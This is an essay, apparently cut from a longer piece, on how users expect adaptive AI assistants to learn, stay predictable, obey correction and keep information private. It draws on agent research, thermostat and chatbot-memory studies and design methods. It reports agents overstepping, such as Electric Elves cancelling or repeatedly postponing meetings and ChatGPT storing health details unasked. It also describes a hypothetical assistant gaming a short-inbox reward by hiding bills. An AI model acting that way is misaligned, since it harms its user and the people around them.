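| It will obey correction | The old behaviour will come back | She deletes a rule and finds it there again the next morning |
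| It will keep what it learns private | Other people will find out, or it will use the information where it doesn't belong | A draft reply to a client mentions her hospital appointment |

No system can fully meet all four. Whenever the assistant learns something about Ines, her understanding of how it behaves becomes slightly out of date. It might need her calendar and phone records to tell a one-day request from a lasting preference, which gives it more to keep private. Obedience also conflicts with predictability, because the assistant will be erratic if it changes its habits after one correction but will seem to ignore her first two corrections if it waits for a third.

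### The argument over agents in the 1990s

Pattie Maes of MIT wanted software that worked like a personal assistant. In a 1994 article quoted in Elon University's collection of predictions, she described agents that become competent by learning from their users and from other users' agents. Lecture notes from Brandeis University organize her argument under competence and trust. Her email agent watched what a user did with each message, compared new messages with similar old ones, and calculated how confident it was about what to do. The user set two confidence thresholds. The agent made a suggestion when its confidence passed the lower threshold and acted when it passed the higher one.

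Maes expected users to come to trust an agent gradually, by seeing many of its suggestions before they let it act. "Trust has to be earned, and that always takes time," she told an interviewer in 1995, according to Elon University. She also accepted that agents would always make mistakes, as people do with delegated work. Her method gives users good evidence of how the agent handles common messages but much less of how it handles rare ones, and the agent keeps learning after they stop reading its suggestions.

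Donald Norman thought the main difficulties with agents would be social. In *How Might People Interact with Agents* (Norman, 1997), first published in 1994, he argued that people need to feel in control of what machines do for them. He pointed out that drivers took decades to accept the automatic choke and transmission, and admitted that he would not fly in a plane without pilots. He also worried that people would expect too much of agents. People assume that a program that recognises spoken words also understands language, and giving it a human face leads them to expect even more.

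Norman predicted that users would at first want a report of everything an agent did. Once they trusted it, full reports would annoy them, but they would still want to be able to check, just as people look over bank statements that seldom contain an error. Reporting less as trust grows suits an agent that stays the same, but an agent that is still learning keeps changing its behaviour while its reports become less frequent.

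The best-known critic of agents was Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, who debated Maes twice in 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records their debates. Shneiderman favoured direct manipulation, in which people act on visible objects and can quickly reverse what they do. His film-finding program showed thousands of films as dots on a chart, and users narrowed them down with sliders. He argued that people take responsibility for decisions when they understand and control the tool. He said that operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms who cannot predict what an automatic system will do are likely to switch it off in an emergency, even if it could have helped.

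Maes replied that the web was too large and disorganised to control with sliders, and that people with too much to do have to delegate. She gave the example of her car, which she didn't want to learn to repair, however good the tools were. She had chosen to work on tasks where mistakes did little harm, such as recommending web pages, because an agent that was always right would be very hard to build. Much of the disagreement came from the two sides having different tasks in mind, as Maes pointed out.

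By the end, Maes and Shneiderman agreed on a good deal. Maes said that users must understand an agent and be able to bypass it. Shneiderman accepted adaptation that users can't see, such as a car engine adjusting to the temperature, as long as they can still predict the result. This condition works well for engines but is harder to apply to Ines's assistant, because she wants it to adapt the result itself, which is where her mail goes.

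#### Whether people distrust intelligence as such

Researchers at early meetings on safe agents said that commercial and military decision-makers often voiced concern about fully autonomous agents, and that people inherently distrust anything intelligent that humans do not control. They offered this as a reason for research on safe agents, not as a survey finding. Norman's reluctance to board a pilotless plane fits their claim, but his examples from cars suggest that such distrust can fade.

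Other researchers at these meetings thought the problem was communication, because an agent with a poor representation of its user's interests will do things the user did not intend. This explanation fits later evidence better. Many people have bought learning devices and confided in chatbots, and they mostly complain about specific mistakes the systems made.

### Living with a learning thermostat

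The Nest, which went on sale in 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It cost $249, while an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. Over about a week, it built a heating and cooling schedule from its owners' adjustments, and it kept revising the schedule after that. If its sensor detected no movement for about two hours, it treated the house as empty and changed the temperature to save energy.

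Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had bought a Nest thermostat, and ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks. The owners liked the Nest overall, mainly because it looked good and they could control it from their phones. They were less happy with its learning. Nine participants said it remembered their settings well enough, and eight said the learning did not work well.

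One man was satisfied with his Nest thermostat in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had visited and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down, and the Nest treated this as a daily routine. "I can't train it to make different assumptions," he complained. The Nest recorded changes in temperature but had no way to record that a guest was visiting, and its owner had no convenient way to mark an adjustment as temporary.

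Another owner deleted the temporary settings that his Nest had saved, and when it then stopped learning from his adjustments, he assumed he was to blame. A third kept telling the thermostat he was at home whenever it switched to its empty-house setting, and later suspected he had taught it never to switch. Months later, he decided it was on the wrong wall to detect people. The Nest did not explain its behaviour, so neither man could check his theory.

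Some owners changed their habits to suit the way the Nest thermostat learns. One erased a schedule that was "all over the map" and then limited himself to three adjustments a day. A father of two set the schedule by hand because he didn't want the Nest to learn from his family, who he thought chose wasteful temperatures. "Learn what I mean" is ambiguous for a shared device, since the people in a house may want different things.

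Most of the main users were technically skilled, and 18 of the 19 were men. People with less interest in gadgets might understand the thermostat's learning even less, or they might leave the device alone and have fewer problems. Even among these enthusiasts, most looked at the schedule less often once it seemed acceptable. Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014) studied Nest owners again in *Making Sustainability Sustainable* and found that the device only temporarily changed how people controlled their heating and cooling.

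### Menus that rearrange themselves

Menu experiments measure the conflict between personal fit and predictability more directly. In 1989, Jeffrey Mitchell and Ben Shneiderman had 63 people use both a fixed menu and one that moved frequently chosen items to the top. People were slower with the changing menu on the first set of tasks. They showed no speed difference between the menus on the second set, but 81% preferred the fixed one.

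In 2004, Leah Findlater and Joanna McGrenere tested three menu designs with 27 people: one that stayed fixed, one that adapted automatically, and one that users could rearrange themselves. The fixed menu was faster than the adaptive one. The menu users could rearrange was about as fast as the fixed one under some conditions, and most participants liked it best. Participants seem to have objected less to a personalised menu than to one that changed without their input.

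A program can also leave the menu where it is and copy the likeliest commands to a separate shortcut area. Suppose that checking this area takes c seconds, finding a command in the full menu takes m seconds, and the shortcuts contain the right command a fraction a of the time. Someone who always checks the shortcuts first takes on average

c + (1 − a)m

seconds, so the shortcuts save time only if a > c/m. If c is 0.5 and m is 2, they need to be right more than 25% of the time. After months of practice, the same person might find a command in the full menu in 0.8 seconds, and the shortcuts would then have to be right about 63% of the time. Adaptation that helps a beginner can therefore slow down an expert, who has more to lose when the layout changes.

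Krzysztof Gajos and four colleagues tested a design like this in 2008. They varied how accurate the shortcuts were and how easily people could predict which commands would appear there. Greater accuracy and greater predictability both made people more satisfied. Raising accuracy from 50% to 70% increased speed and use of the shortcuts more than making them predictable did, which surprised the researchers. Shneiderman's emphasis on predictability therefore doesn't hold for every task. But a bad shortcut wastes only half a second, and nobody in the experiment could miss something as serious as a final demand for payment because of one.

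### What assistants remember about people

The office agents of the Electric Elves project ran continuously from June to December 2000. The project's designers had meant to study how agents coordinate as a team, but Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) report in *Electric Elves* that privacy and social norms emerged as research problems they had not anticipated. An agent that tells colleagues its user will be late also reveals something about where that person is. The agents also postponed one meeting almost 50 times, which any human assistant would have known was rude. The agents' users were only about a dozen people who worked together, and strangers might have objected sooner.

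Chatbots now hold far more personal information, and many users don't know how. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, using ChatGPT's memory as the main example. They found four mental models:

- Some people thought that the memory lasted only as long as one conversation.
- Others thought that the company added their conversations to the model's training data.
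- A third group described a system that selects or summarises what they say and stores it for later, which is closest to how such memories work.
- Others said they did not know. Even an AI researcher in the sample had never used the feature.

Some people who believed that saved memories were used as training data feared that the model would reveal their secrets to strangers. Saved memories do not create this risk, because they are stored separately from the model's weights. But companies may also train models on users' conversations, so the fear is reasonable. The belief that the system remembers nothing after a conversation ends is more dangerous, because it gives people a reason to say things they would not want saved.

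Two studies used donated histories to examine what ChatGPT had stored. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,050 memories from 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) covers 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In both studies, ChatGPT had saved at least 95% of the memories without an explicit request.

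Users did not necessarily object to that 95%. Both groups searched people's messages for words such as "remember", so they would have missed a user who described a project at length in the hope that ChatGPT would keep the details. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. The sensitive entries are harder to justify, because OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save things like health information unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of their participants, though this figure is approximate because the language model they used to classify the entries agreed with human checkers only 74% of the time.

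Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the memories to be directly grounded in what the user had said, so invention was not the main problem. Zaman and Hoque describe an error that may be more common, in which a system treats a passing symptom as a lasting fact about a person. The Nest made the same kind of mistake with the pregnant guest.

#### What people want forgotten

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, asked 146 American users about times they had wanted an AI to forget something. They sorted the 179 incidents into 15 categories, some of which, such as moments of emotional vulnerability, are not on the usual lists of sensitive data. They recruited only people who had wanted something forgotten, so the study can't show how common the wish is. It also explains why existing controls often fail. Users can open a temporary chat that leaves no memory, but they have to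 choose it before they start and may realise only afterwards that they have said too much.

The same people may also want the assistant to remember more. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a chatbot for managing stress, one version remembered measurements from a wearable device. Some users praised this memory, while a participant without it wished the chatbot would look for patterns in past conversations. Both groups wanted it to remember more of what they had said. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), based on interviews with users of AI companions, found that people also care about when a companion brings up a memory. For example, mentioning a bereavement during a joke may be wrong even if the assistant was right to remember it.

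Users find correcting these systems particularly frustrating. *PAIR* (2026) describes a companion agent that estimates its users' emotions. Six participants said it had taken in their feedback, but nine said their corrections did not last or they had eventually given up correcting it. Twelve reported that it forgot things, and one found that it treated occasional activities as regular habits. When people stop correcting an agent because it doesn't help, their silence may look the same as that of satisfied users.

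### When a familiar assistant disappears

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model and removed GPT-4o for most users. It brought GPT-4o back as an option within days, after users protested, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Although OpenAI was replacing one frozen model with another, this is still the clearest evidence of how strongly people can react when an assistant they know changes overnight.

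*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts tagged #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One user had named the assistant Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Lai suggests that taking away the choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. But both measures come from words in the same posts, and a longer or angrier post is likely to contain more of both kinds of language. The posts came from only 381 accounts.

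Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. In the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, these were the main ones:

| Reason | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of replies | 31% |
| Users' rights | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
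| Personalised support and shared history | 11% |

A language model sorted the posts, and a post could count towards two reasons. The last row is interesting because a company could carry saved memories over to a new model. That would probably not have been enough for most of these protesters, because they missed the way GPT-4o replied as well as the information it had saved about them.

Users called the newer models cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the claim that these models had lost empathy and concluded that they had not. People can notice a real change in an assistant and still be wrong about what changed.

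OpenAI had also confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI presented this as a safety measure, and a model that handles a crisis better may well be worth an abrupt change of tone. But the user loses a familiar assistant when they are most likely to be relying on it.

### Slow drift and growing trust

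Users noticed GPT-4o's removal within hours, but slow changes attract much less attention. Suppose Ines's assistant wrongly hides about three messages a month, and that number rises by 10% every month. She is unlikely to notice the first increase, which is about a third of a message. After a year, the assistant will be hiding more than nine messages a month.

A user may check an agent's decisions less often because a hundred correct ones in a row feel like proof that it is reliable. That record only supports an error rate below about 3%, which could still mean three mistakes a day if the agent handles 100 messages daily.

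People can come to trust a system more even when it isn't getting better. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared personalised chatbots with an ordinary one over several sessions. Participants rated the chatbot as more competent over time, and this small but clear increase did not depend on whether its replies were personalised. In the companion study, users gave the agent an average of 5.37 out of 7 for learning over time, although its errors in judging how positive or negative they felt did not decline significantly. The agent may have improved too little for the study to detect.

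*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a paper on the same agent, found that people's opening accounts of their feelings became 3.4% shorter each day, or about 36% shorter over two weeks, while their ratings of the agent's helpfulness rose slightly. They may have learned to express themselves efficiently, or expected the agent to fill in the rest. Either way, the agent had less information with which to detect changes in their circumstances.

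None of these studies shows people following bad advice because of an earlier run of good advice, but older research on automation comes closer. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published experiments in which people supervised an automatic fault detector while doing other tasks. Participants missed many more of the detector's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When supervising the detector was their only task, they did it well. Most people who use an assistant are also busy with something else.

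An update that makes an AI system more accurate can still lead its users to make more mistakes, as Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019. Suppose an AI adviser is right in 80% of cases, and all its mistakes concern one recognisable type of case. A user who has learned this handles those cases alone, gets them right, and follows the advice in the rest, so together they make no mistakes. An update then raises the adviser's accuracy to 90% but spreads its mistakes evenly over all cases. The user still accepts advice on the same 80% of cases, and 10% of that advice is now wrong. Together they now get 8% of all cases wrong, although the adviser makes half as many mistakes as before. An adaptive agent could cause this problem repeatedly, without any announcement to warn users.

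### How far designers should trust what users say

A designer might reasonably pay little attention to users' fears if users misunderstand how memory works and overlook slow drift. One Nest owner's experience seems to support this view. While he was working at home, the thermostat wrongly registered the house as empty and let it warm to about 80°F. He switched off the feature that detects an empty house, then walked past the sensor every hour for six hours in case it was still active. A week later, he found that the air conditioning had been running all day while nobody was home. He regretted switching the feature off but left it off because he expected it to fail again.

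He had reacted to a failure he could feel. The opposite failure is cooling an empty house, which is easy to miss. It happened in four of the ten households that kept diaries. A designer who counted complaints would probably hear more about the first problem, regardless of which wasted more energy.

But the owner whose daughter visited identified a real design fault without knowing anything about the algorithm. Users can usually tell when a system has misunderstood them or ignored a correction, because they know what they meant. Participants in Xu and colleagues' study also identified information they wanted forgotten that a designer would not have known to protect from any standard list. Users are much less reliable at judging why something went wrong, how often it happens, and whether there are problems they can't see.

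The evidence on what users expect is thinnest in areas such as medicine and driving, where mistakes matter most. Surveys of patients, clinicians and drivers usually ask about AI or automation in general, and seldom about a product that keeps learning during use. Someone who is happy for an AI to read a scan might answer differently if it would be using different rules next month. Neither findings from thermostat owners and chatbot users nor a questionnaire alone can show what these groups expect. Shneiderman asked in 1997 for studies of real users doing real tasks, with satisfaction as a secondary measure. For an adaptive agent, such a study would have to last long enough for both the agent and its users to change.

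## Designing adaptation that users can predict and correct

Designers can rely on users to set limits and point out misunderstandings, but must measure failures themselves. Users' four expectations of an adaptive agent translate into requirements that a maker can test:

| Expectation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| It will learn what I mean | A correction applies only to the cases, and for the time, that the user intended |
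| It will stay predictable | An update keeps the abilities the user relies on, and the user hears about changes that matter |
| It will obey correction | No later update brings back behaviour that the user has forbidden |
| It will keep what it learns private | The user can see what the agent has stored and decide where it may use it |

### Limits that users set

After Friday, the personal agent in Electric Elves, had cancelled important meetings, its designers rebuilt it to plan ahead. Scerri and colleagues found in daily use that people still sometimes wanted to overrule its judgement about when to act alone. Users knew things the designers didn't, such as how reliably they answered messages in their office, but they couldn't express this as the probabilities and rewards in Friday's planning program. The designers therefore built a tool for entering four kinds of constraint:

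- A forbidden state is a situation that Friday must never bring about. Some users protected their lunch by forbidding it to move a meeting to noon.
- A forbidden action is something Friday must not do in a certain situation. For example, users could forbid it to do anything except ask them if they were in their office when a meeting was due.
- A required state is a situation that Friday must eventually reach.
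- A required action is one that Friday must eventually take.

Planning of this kind normally gives each situation s a single number, which is the reward the agent can expect from there. With constraints, the value has three parts:

V(s) = (F, N, U)

F records whether Friday might break a prohibition if it continues from s. N lists the requirements it is certain to meet, and U is the expected reward. Friday compares options on F first, then on N, and uses U only to choose between options that are equal on both. The convenience of noon for everyone else therefore cannot outweigh the prohibition.

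Prohibitions also rule out earlier steps that could leave the agent with only forbidden options. Suppose a meeting is due at 11:30 and the user is late. The user has forbidden Friday to hold the meeting at noon or to cancel it without permission. Suppose also that if Friday postponed the meeting to 11:45 and the user were still missing then, it could only postpone again to noon or cancel. Friday treats that situation as forbidden too, so it won't postpone to 11:45 if there is any chance of reaching it. At 11:30 it has to do something else, such as telling the others to start.

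Scerri and colleagues proved that an agent following such a plan from a situation where F is false has zero probability of breaking a prohibition. This guarantee depends on which outcomes the model treats as possible, but not on the probabilities it assigns them. If Friday learned that its user is late for 30% of meetings instead of 10%, any plan made only of permitted actions would still respect the ban on noon. The guarantee fails if something happens that the model treats as impossible, such as a colleague moving the meeting by hand.

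The algorithm counts a requirement as met only if the agent is certain to meet it within a fixed number of steps. If a user answers half of Friday's messages, Friday has a 99.9% chance of getting an answer within ten attempts, but the algorithm still does not treat an answer as certain. This rule excludes some good plans, but it also excludes the open-ended promises that Gordon's method allows. If a prohibition and a requirement conflict, the prohibition takes precedence, and the agent can detect the conflict in advance and warn the user.

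Scerri and colleagues measured the effect of constraints by combining the ten different ones their users had entered. These removed 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in Friday's model of a meeting and reduced the average number of options in the remaining situations from 3.3 to 2.5. Planning became 28% faster in this model and 53% faster in an enlarged version. No single user was able or willing to supply ten constraints, so the agent still made most of the decisions.

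How much harm the constraints prevented is less clear. The earlier failures did not recur, but the new planner also accounted for how harmful a mistake would be, and its designers had limited it to three postponements per meeting. Some users adapted to Friday instead of restricting it, coming to meetings a minute or two early in case the agent treated them as late and postponed the meeting for everyone.

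### An agent that shares its user's aims

Constraints only cover problems somebody has thought of. In *User-agent value alignment*, a paper for AAAI's symposium on safe learning agents, Shapiro and Schachter (2002) tried to give the agent the user's aims as well. They started from the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one party has to delegate work to another whose interests differ. The usual solution is to pay the agent for results the principal wants. With software, the agent and the user may also perceive different things. Ines cares whether she pays her bills on time, but her email assistant perceives only senders, words and clicks.

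Shapiro and Gervasio, in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, summarise the solution as two conditions. The first, structural alignment, means that the agent can affect the user's welfare only through things that its own reward takes into account. Let U be the user's utility, a the agent's action, and x everything that enters the agent's reward. The condition is then

E[U | x, a] = E[U | x]

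where E stands for the expected value. Once x is known, the choice of action makes no further difference to how well the user can expect to do. An assistant that earns a reward for a short inbox fails this condition, because it can shorten the inbox by hiding a bill, and the reward takes no account of the late fee.

The designer then sets the agent's reward for each x to the utility that the user can expect in that situation, R(x) = E[U | x]. The expected reward of an action is

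E[R | a] = Σ P(x | a) · E[U | x] = E[U | a]

so the action that earns the agent most is also the best one for the user. Shapiro and Gervasio call this functional alignment. A designer can always achieve it, because x can include all of the agent's own actions and observations, in which case structural alignment holds automatically.

Suppose hiding a message that Ines doesn't need is worth 1 point to her, and hiding one she does need costs her 200. The assistant can tell suppliers from strangers but cannot tell which messages she needs. If she needs 2% of the doubtful messages from suppliers, the reward for hiding one should be

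0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 200 = −3.02

If she needs only 0.1% of strangers' messages, the expected reward for hiding one is about +0.80. Showing a message is worth 0, so the assistant will show the suppliers' messages and hide the strangers'. About one in 1,000 of the messages it hides will still be one she needed, because alignment does not help it detect which ones those are.

Shapiro and Gervasio call the result the "be all you can be" guarantee, because an aligned agent does everything it can for the user, and its designers know this before it starts learning. The guarantee therefore still holds as the agent learns how to earn its reward. But if an update changes the reward or gives the agent a new ability, such as answering mail, the designers have to establish alignment again.

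The proof also assumes that somebody can find out the user's utility in every situation the agent distinguishes. With 20 yes-or-no features and two actions, there are about two million combinations to assess. Shapiro and Gervasio acknowledge that this can become a large task unless the designer finds a few features that are good proxies for what the user cares about. The answers also go out of date. If Ines takes on a client she found through a cold email, messages from strangers become more valuable to her, and the old reward is wrong.

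Users may not be able to judge whether a reward is right. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) analyses what happens when people are mistaken about what an agent's actions do. Suppose Ines wants her bills kept in view, and thinks that "archive" does this and "snooze" hides them, when the reverse is true. A reward for archiving would look right to her but hide her bills, and she would reject a reward for snoozing even though it would keep them in view. Since no reward would both work and look right to her, the designer has to correct her misunderstanding before asking what she wants.

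### Updates that keep old strengths

An update can also make a user's mental model of the AI wrong, so the user may make more mistakes even though the AI's advice has become more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) showed this with CAJA, a game in which people make decisions with advice from an AI teammate. The game was new to all the players, so their existing skills mattered little, and they did well mainly by learning when to trust the advice.

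A compatibility score measures how much of the old version's success an update keeps:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Take the adviser described earlier, which is right in 80 of 100 cases and whose user handles the other 20 correctly without it. Two possible updates are both right in 90 cases:

| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
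| Right in all 100 cases | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Right in the original 80 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Compatibility | – | 87.5% | 100% |
| Team's mistakes if the user's habits stay the same | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Update A makes half as many mistakes as the old version, but all of them are in cases where the user now accepts its advice without checking. Although high, its score of 87.5% is the lowest possible for these two accuracies, because a version that makes only ten mistakes must get at least 70 of the 80 cases that the old version got right. A maker should therefore compare the score with its possible range as well as with 100%.

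Bansal and colleagues train for compatibility by adding a penalty, weighted by λ, for mistakes that the old version did not make. Suppose a third candidate, update C, makes 12 mistakes, all in cases that the old version also got wrong. Ordinary training would select update A, which makes ten. With λ = 0.5, each new mistake counts as 1.5, so update A's ten new mistakes total 15 and update C's 12 old ones total 12. Training now selects update C, which is slightly less accurate but doesn't surprise the user with new mistakes.

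On three data sets, covering reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, the method made updates somewhat more compatible with little loss of accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), which describes the same method, notes that pushing compatibility further generally reduces accuracy. That paper tailors the penalty to individual users, which can improve the trade-off because people rely on an agent for different things.

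The score has weaknesses that matter for an email assistant. It counts a misfiled newsletter and a hidden final demand equally, so the makers would have to weight cases by how much harm a mistake would do. They should also compare each update with the version Ines is used to, which may be several months old, rather than with last night's version. The calculation also assumes that her habits stay the same. If someone told her where update A makes its mistakes, and she could recognise those ten cases, she could handle them herself and the team would go back to making no mistakes.

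### Telling users what changed

In 2019, Saleema Amershi and colleagues published 18 guidelines for products that use AI. One is to "update and adapt cautiously", limiting disruptive changes. Others are to tell users when the system's capabilities change, explain why it did something, make its mistakes easy to correct, and show how a user's action will affect its future behaviour. The researchers asked 49 design practitioners to apply the guidelines to 20 popular products. The study showed that designers could understand the guidelines and find examples of them, but it did not show that following them makes a product less harmful.

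A useful notice describes changes in behaviour. If the assistant tells Ines, "This rule would have hidden 14 messages last month, and you replied to two of them," she can judge the rule without understanding the algorithm. She couldn't do that from "We've improved your filters." The assistant can produce such a notice by running a proposed rule over old mail. If it has retrained its weights instead, it can run the old and new versions on the same mail and show the messages they would treat differently.

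Todd Kulesza and colleagues showed in 2015 that explanations can also help people correct a system. Their prototype sorted messages into folders, showed users which words led to each decision, and let them change how much those words counted. Its users scored 52% higher on understanding how their system worked than people who used an ordinary learning system, and they corrected mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

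A simplified version of their method could fix the printing firm's invoice. Suppose the word "invoice" multiplies the odds of the Bills folder by 6, and each of three mentions of "offer" divides them by 3. If the odds start even, they become

6 / (3 × 3 × 3) ≈ 0.22 to 1

which is a probability of about 18%, so the invoice goes to Newsletters. If Ines sees this and raises the factor for "invoice" to 60, the probability rises to about 69%. She has corrected the cause with one change, where moving messages by hand might take many examples. But this also affects mail from a fraudster with a fake invoice, so the assistant should show her which other messages would move before it makes the change.

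Large language models are harder to explain this way, because their behaviour does not come from a list of word weights. An alternative is to test what an agent has concluded about the user. *User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy* (Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a method in which an agent explains the reward it has inferred from a person's demonstrations, and a human tester says whether the explanation is right. The agent then gives less weight to rewards that fit the demonstrations but not the person's intention. Because this happens during learning, the tester can correct a wrong reward before the agent acts on it.

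Some faults appear only once an agent is in use, so users also need a way to report them then. Saisubramanian describes a cleaning robot that leaves the floor spotless but sprays water on power sockets. The robot can learn from people's feedback to predict such side effects and plan around them, as long as the early ones are not catastrophic.

More detailed corrections can also help an agent learn faster. Shapiro and Gervasio describe INCA, an assistant for planning the response to spills of hazardous materials. A user could ask it to improve a schedule, or specify particular actions, start times and resources. INCA learned the user's preferences faster from the more detailed instructions, but giving them took more work.

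### Undoing a change and its effects

Users can correct an agent most easily when its actions are reversible. Scerri and colleagues suggested that an agent could make reversible decisions without waiting for the user's answer and let the user undo them afterward. This works for filing, because Ines can move a message back, but not for sending a reply or deleting the only copy of a contract.

An undo button for a learned rule should restore the messages the rule affected and remove anything else the agent derived from the rule. It should also record that the user rejected the rule, so that the agent doesn't learn it again from the same evidence.

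Users need similar controls over memory. Anthropic's Claude app, which added memory in 2025, keeps a separate memory for each project and lets users read and edit a summary of what it remembers. Separate memories make a fact about one client less likely to appear in a letter to another, but they don't stop a fact from coming up in the wrong conversation within the same project. An option to delete the last hour from memory, including any notes made from it, would help users who regret something they have just said.

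### Letting an agent earn autonomy

An agent that asks permission for everything is predictable but not very helpful. For *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers who used coding agents. The engineers found it frustrating to decide how much freedom to give the agents, and the amount of oversight they wanted changed over time. Hedwig, a coding agent, therefore learns guidelines from a developer's decisions and feedback across sessions. It asks less often about work the developer has come to trust it with, and more often about unfamiliar work. The survey is evidence that engineers would welcome such an agent, but not that Hedwig stops asking at the right time.

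Trusting an agent with one kind of task should not automatically mean trusting it with others. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that when a user and an agent face the same problems but have different values, delegating everything is rational only if those values are nearly identical. Delegating a particular kind of task can be rational even when their values differ moderately, if the agent's greater knowledge or abilities make up for the difference. Ines could sensibly let her assistant sort newsletters long before she lets it negotiate with suppliers.

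The amount of evidence it needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose each request for approval costs Ines 0.5 points of attention. A misfiled message costs her 5 points, and a needed message that the assistant hides costs 200. Asking is worthwhile only while the chance of a mistake is above

cost of asking / cost of a mistake

Before the assistant acts alone, its error rate must be below 10% for filing and 0.25% for hiding. Since n trials without an error support an error rate below 3/n, it would need about 30 correct decisions in a row for filing and 1,200 for hiding. At five requests a day, the 1,200 would take most of a working year, and an update that affected hiding would make much of that evidence out of date.

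#### When people approve without reading

This calculation assumes that Ines reads what she approves. People who receive many warnings often stop reading them carefully. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of these alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct, but people learn to dismiss a system's alerts when most of them are unnecessary.

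Suppose the assistant asks Ines for approval 20 times a day, and one request in 200 is a mistake. If she reads only a fifth of the requests properly, she catches about one mistake every ten weeks and approves about four. If the assistant instead asks only about the two riskiest decisions each day, which include 60% of the mistakes, and she reads 90% of those requests properly, she catches almost three times as many mistakes with a tenth of the requests.

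An agent that earns autonomy from approvals makes the problem worse. If Ines reads a quarter of her requests, 1,200 approvals contain only 300 real checks. Those checks can only show that the error rate is below 1%, which is four times the limit for hiding. The assistant then stops sending requests, so she loses the chance to read them. The makers could estimate how carefully she reads by occasionally asking her about a message whose correct folder they already know. They should count only the approvals she gives with enough attention to catch a mistake.

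Scerri and colleagues assigned a penalty to each interruption, with a larger one for a phone message than for a box on the user's screen. Their agent, Friday, asked less often when it expected a slow answer. For a small meeting with the user in the office, their model estimated a value of 14.8 points for acting alone, 41.9 for asking first but keeping the right to act, and −277 for asking and waiting without a time limit. But Friday considered each decision separately, and the researchers noted that sending someone many questions reduces the chance of a quick answer to any of them.

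#### When explanations create false confidence

Explanations can persuade people without helping them judge whether the AI is right. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. An explanation of why a message looks like junk gives Ines reasons to hide it, and she may not think of reasons not to.

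In the same year, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting advice, for instance by having them make their own decision before they saw the AI's. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A maker who chose an explanation by user satisfaction could therefore end up with the one that misleads people most. A better test is to ask users to predict what the agent will do with new messages, and keep the explanation that makes their predictions most accurate.

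### Protecting people other than the user

Even if all of these measures work perfectly, an agent can still treat other people badly. When Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, its user may not have minded, because the delays inconvenienced colleagues. Similarly, an assistant aligned with Ines's utility would ignore a small supplier's need for prompt payment unless Ines cared about it.

Shapiro and Gervasio show in an experiment how fixed rules can help. They used one driving program for several simulated cars and gave each a different reward. The "reckless" driver earned points for near misses. It learned to seek them but could not simply hit the car in front, because the program made it brake in an emergency before its preferences had any influence. Separating permitted actions from preferences in this way protects other drivers from a user with bad aims. The protection would be weaker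 on a real road, because the simulated emergency brake could slow the car instantly and a real one cannot.

In another experiment, the fixed program also helped the car learn. It left only 24 combinations of situation and action to learn about, compared with more than 20,000 for a car that could try anything. The restricted car learned about 100 times faster and was still performing better than the unrestricted one after 250,000 steps of training. Good restrictions can benefit the user as well as everyone else, although bad ones would have prevented the car from finding a better way to drive.

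When employers, makers and users can all set rules, the rules may conflict. *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance* (Myers and Morley, 2002) describes types of conflict between the policies people give to agents, and ways for an agent to keep working despite them. Prohibitions are the easiest rules to combine, because an agent can obey all of them as long as some permitted action remains. Requirements are harder to combine with other rules. For example, if Ines wants the assistant to answer clients within an hour, and her employer forbids it to send anything she hasn't read, it cannot obey both while she is on a train and unable to read its drafts. Under Friday's ordering, it would obey the prohibition, and it could warn Ines of the conflict before she left.

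### Ines's assistant, redesigned

Suppose the makers rebuild the email assistant along these lines. When Ines installs it, she tells it never to hide mail from any company where she has an account. Ordinary code checks each sender against a list of her accounts, and the assistant cannot edit the list or the code. Her employer adds a rule that the assistant may never delete mail, and Ines cannot switch that rule off.

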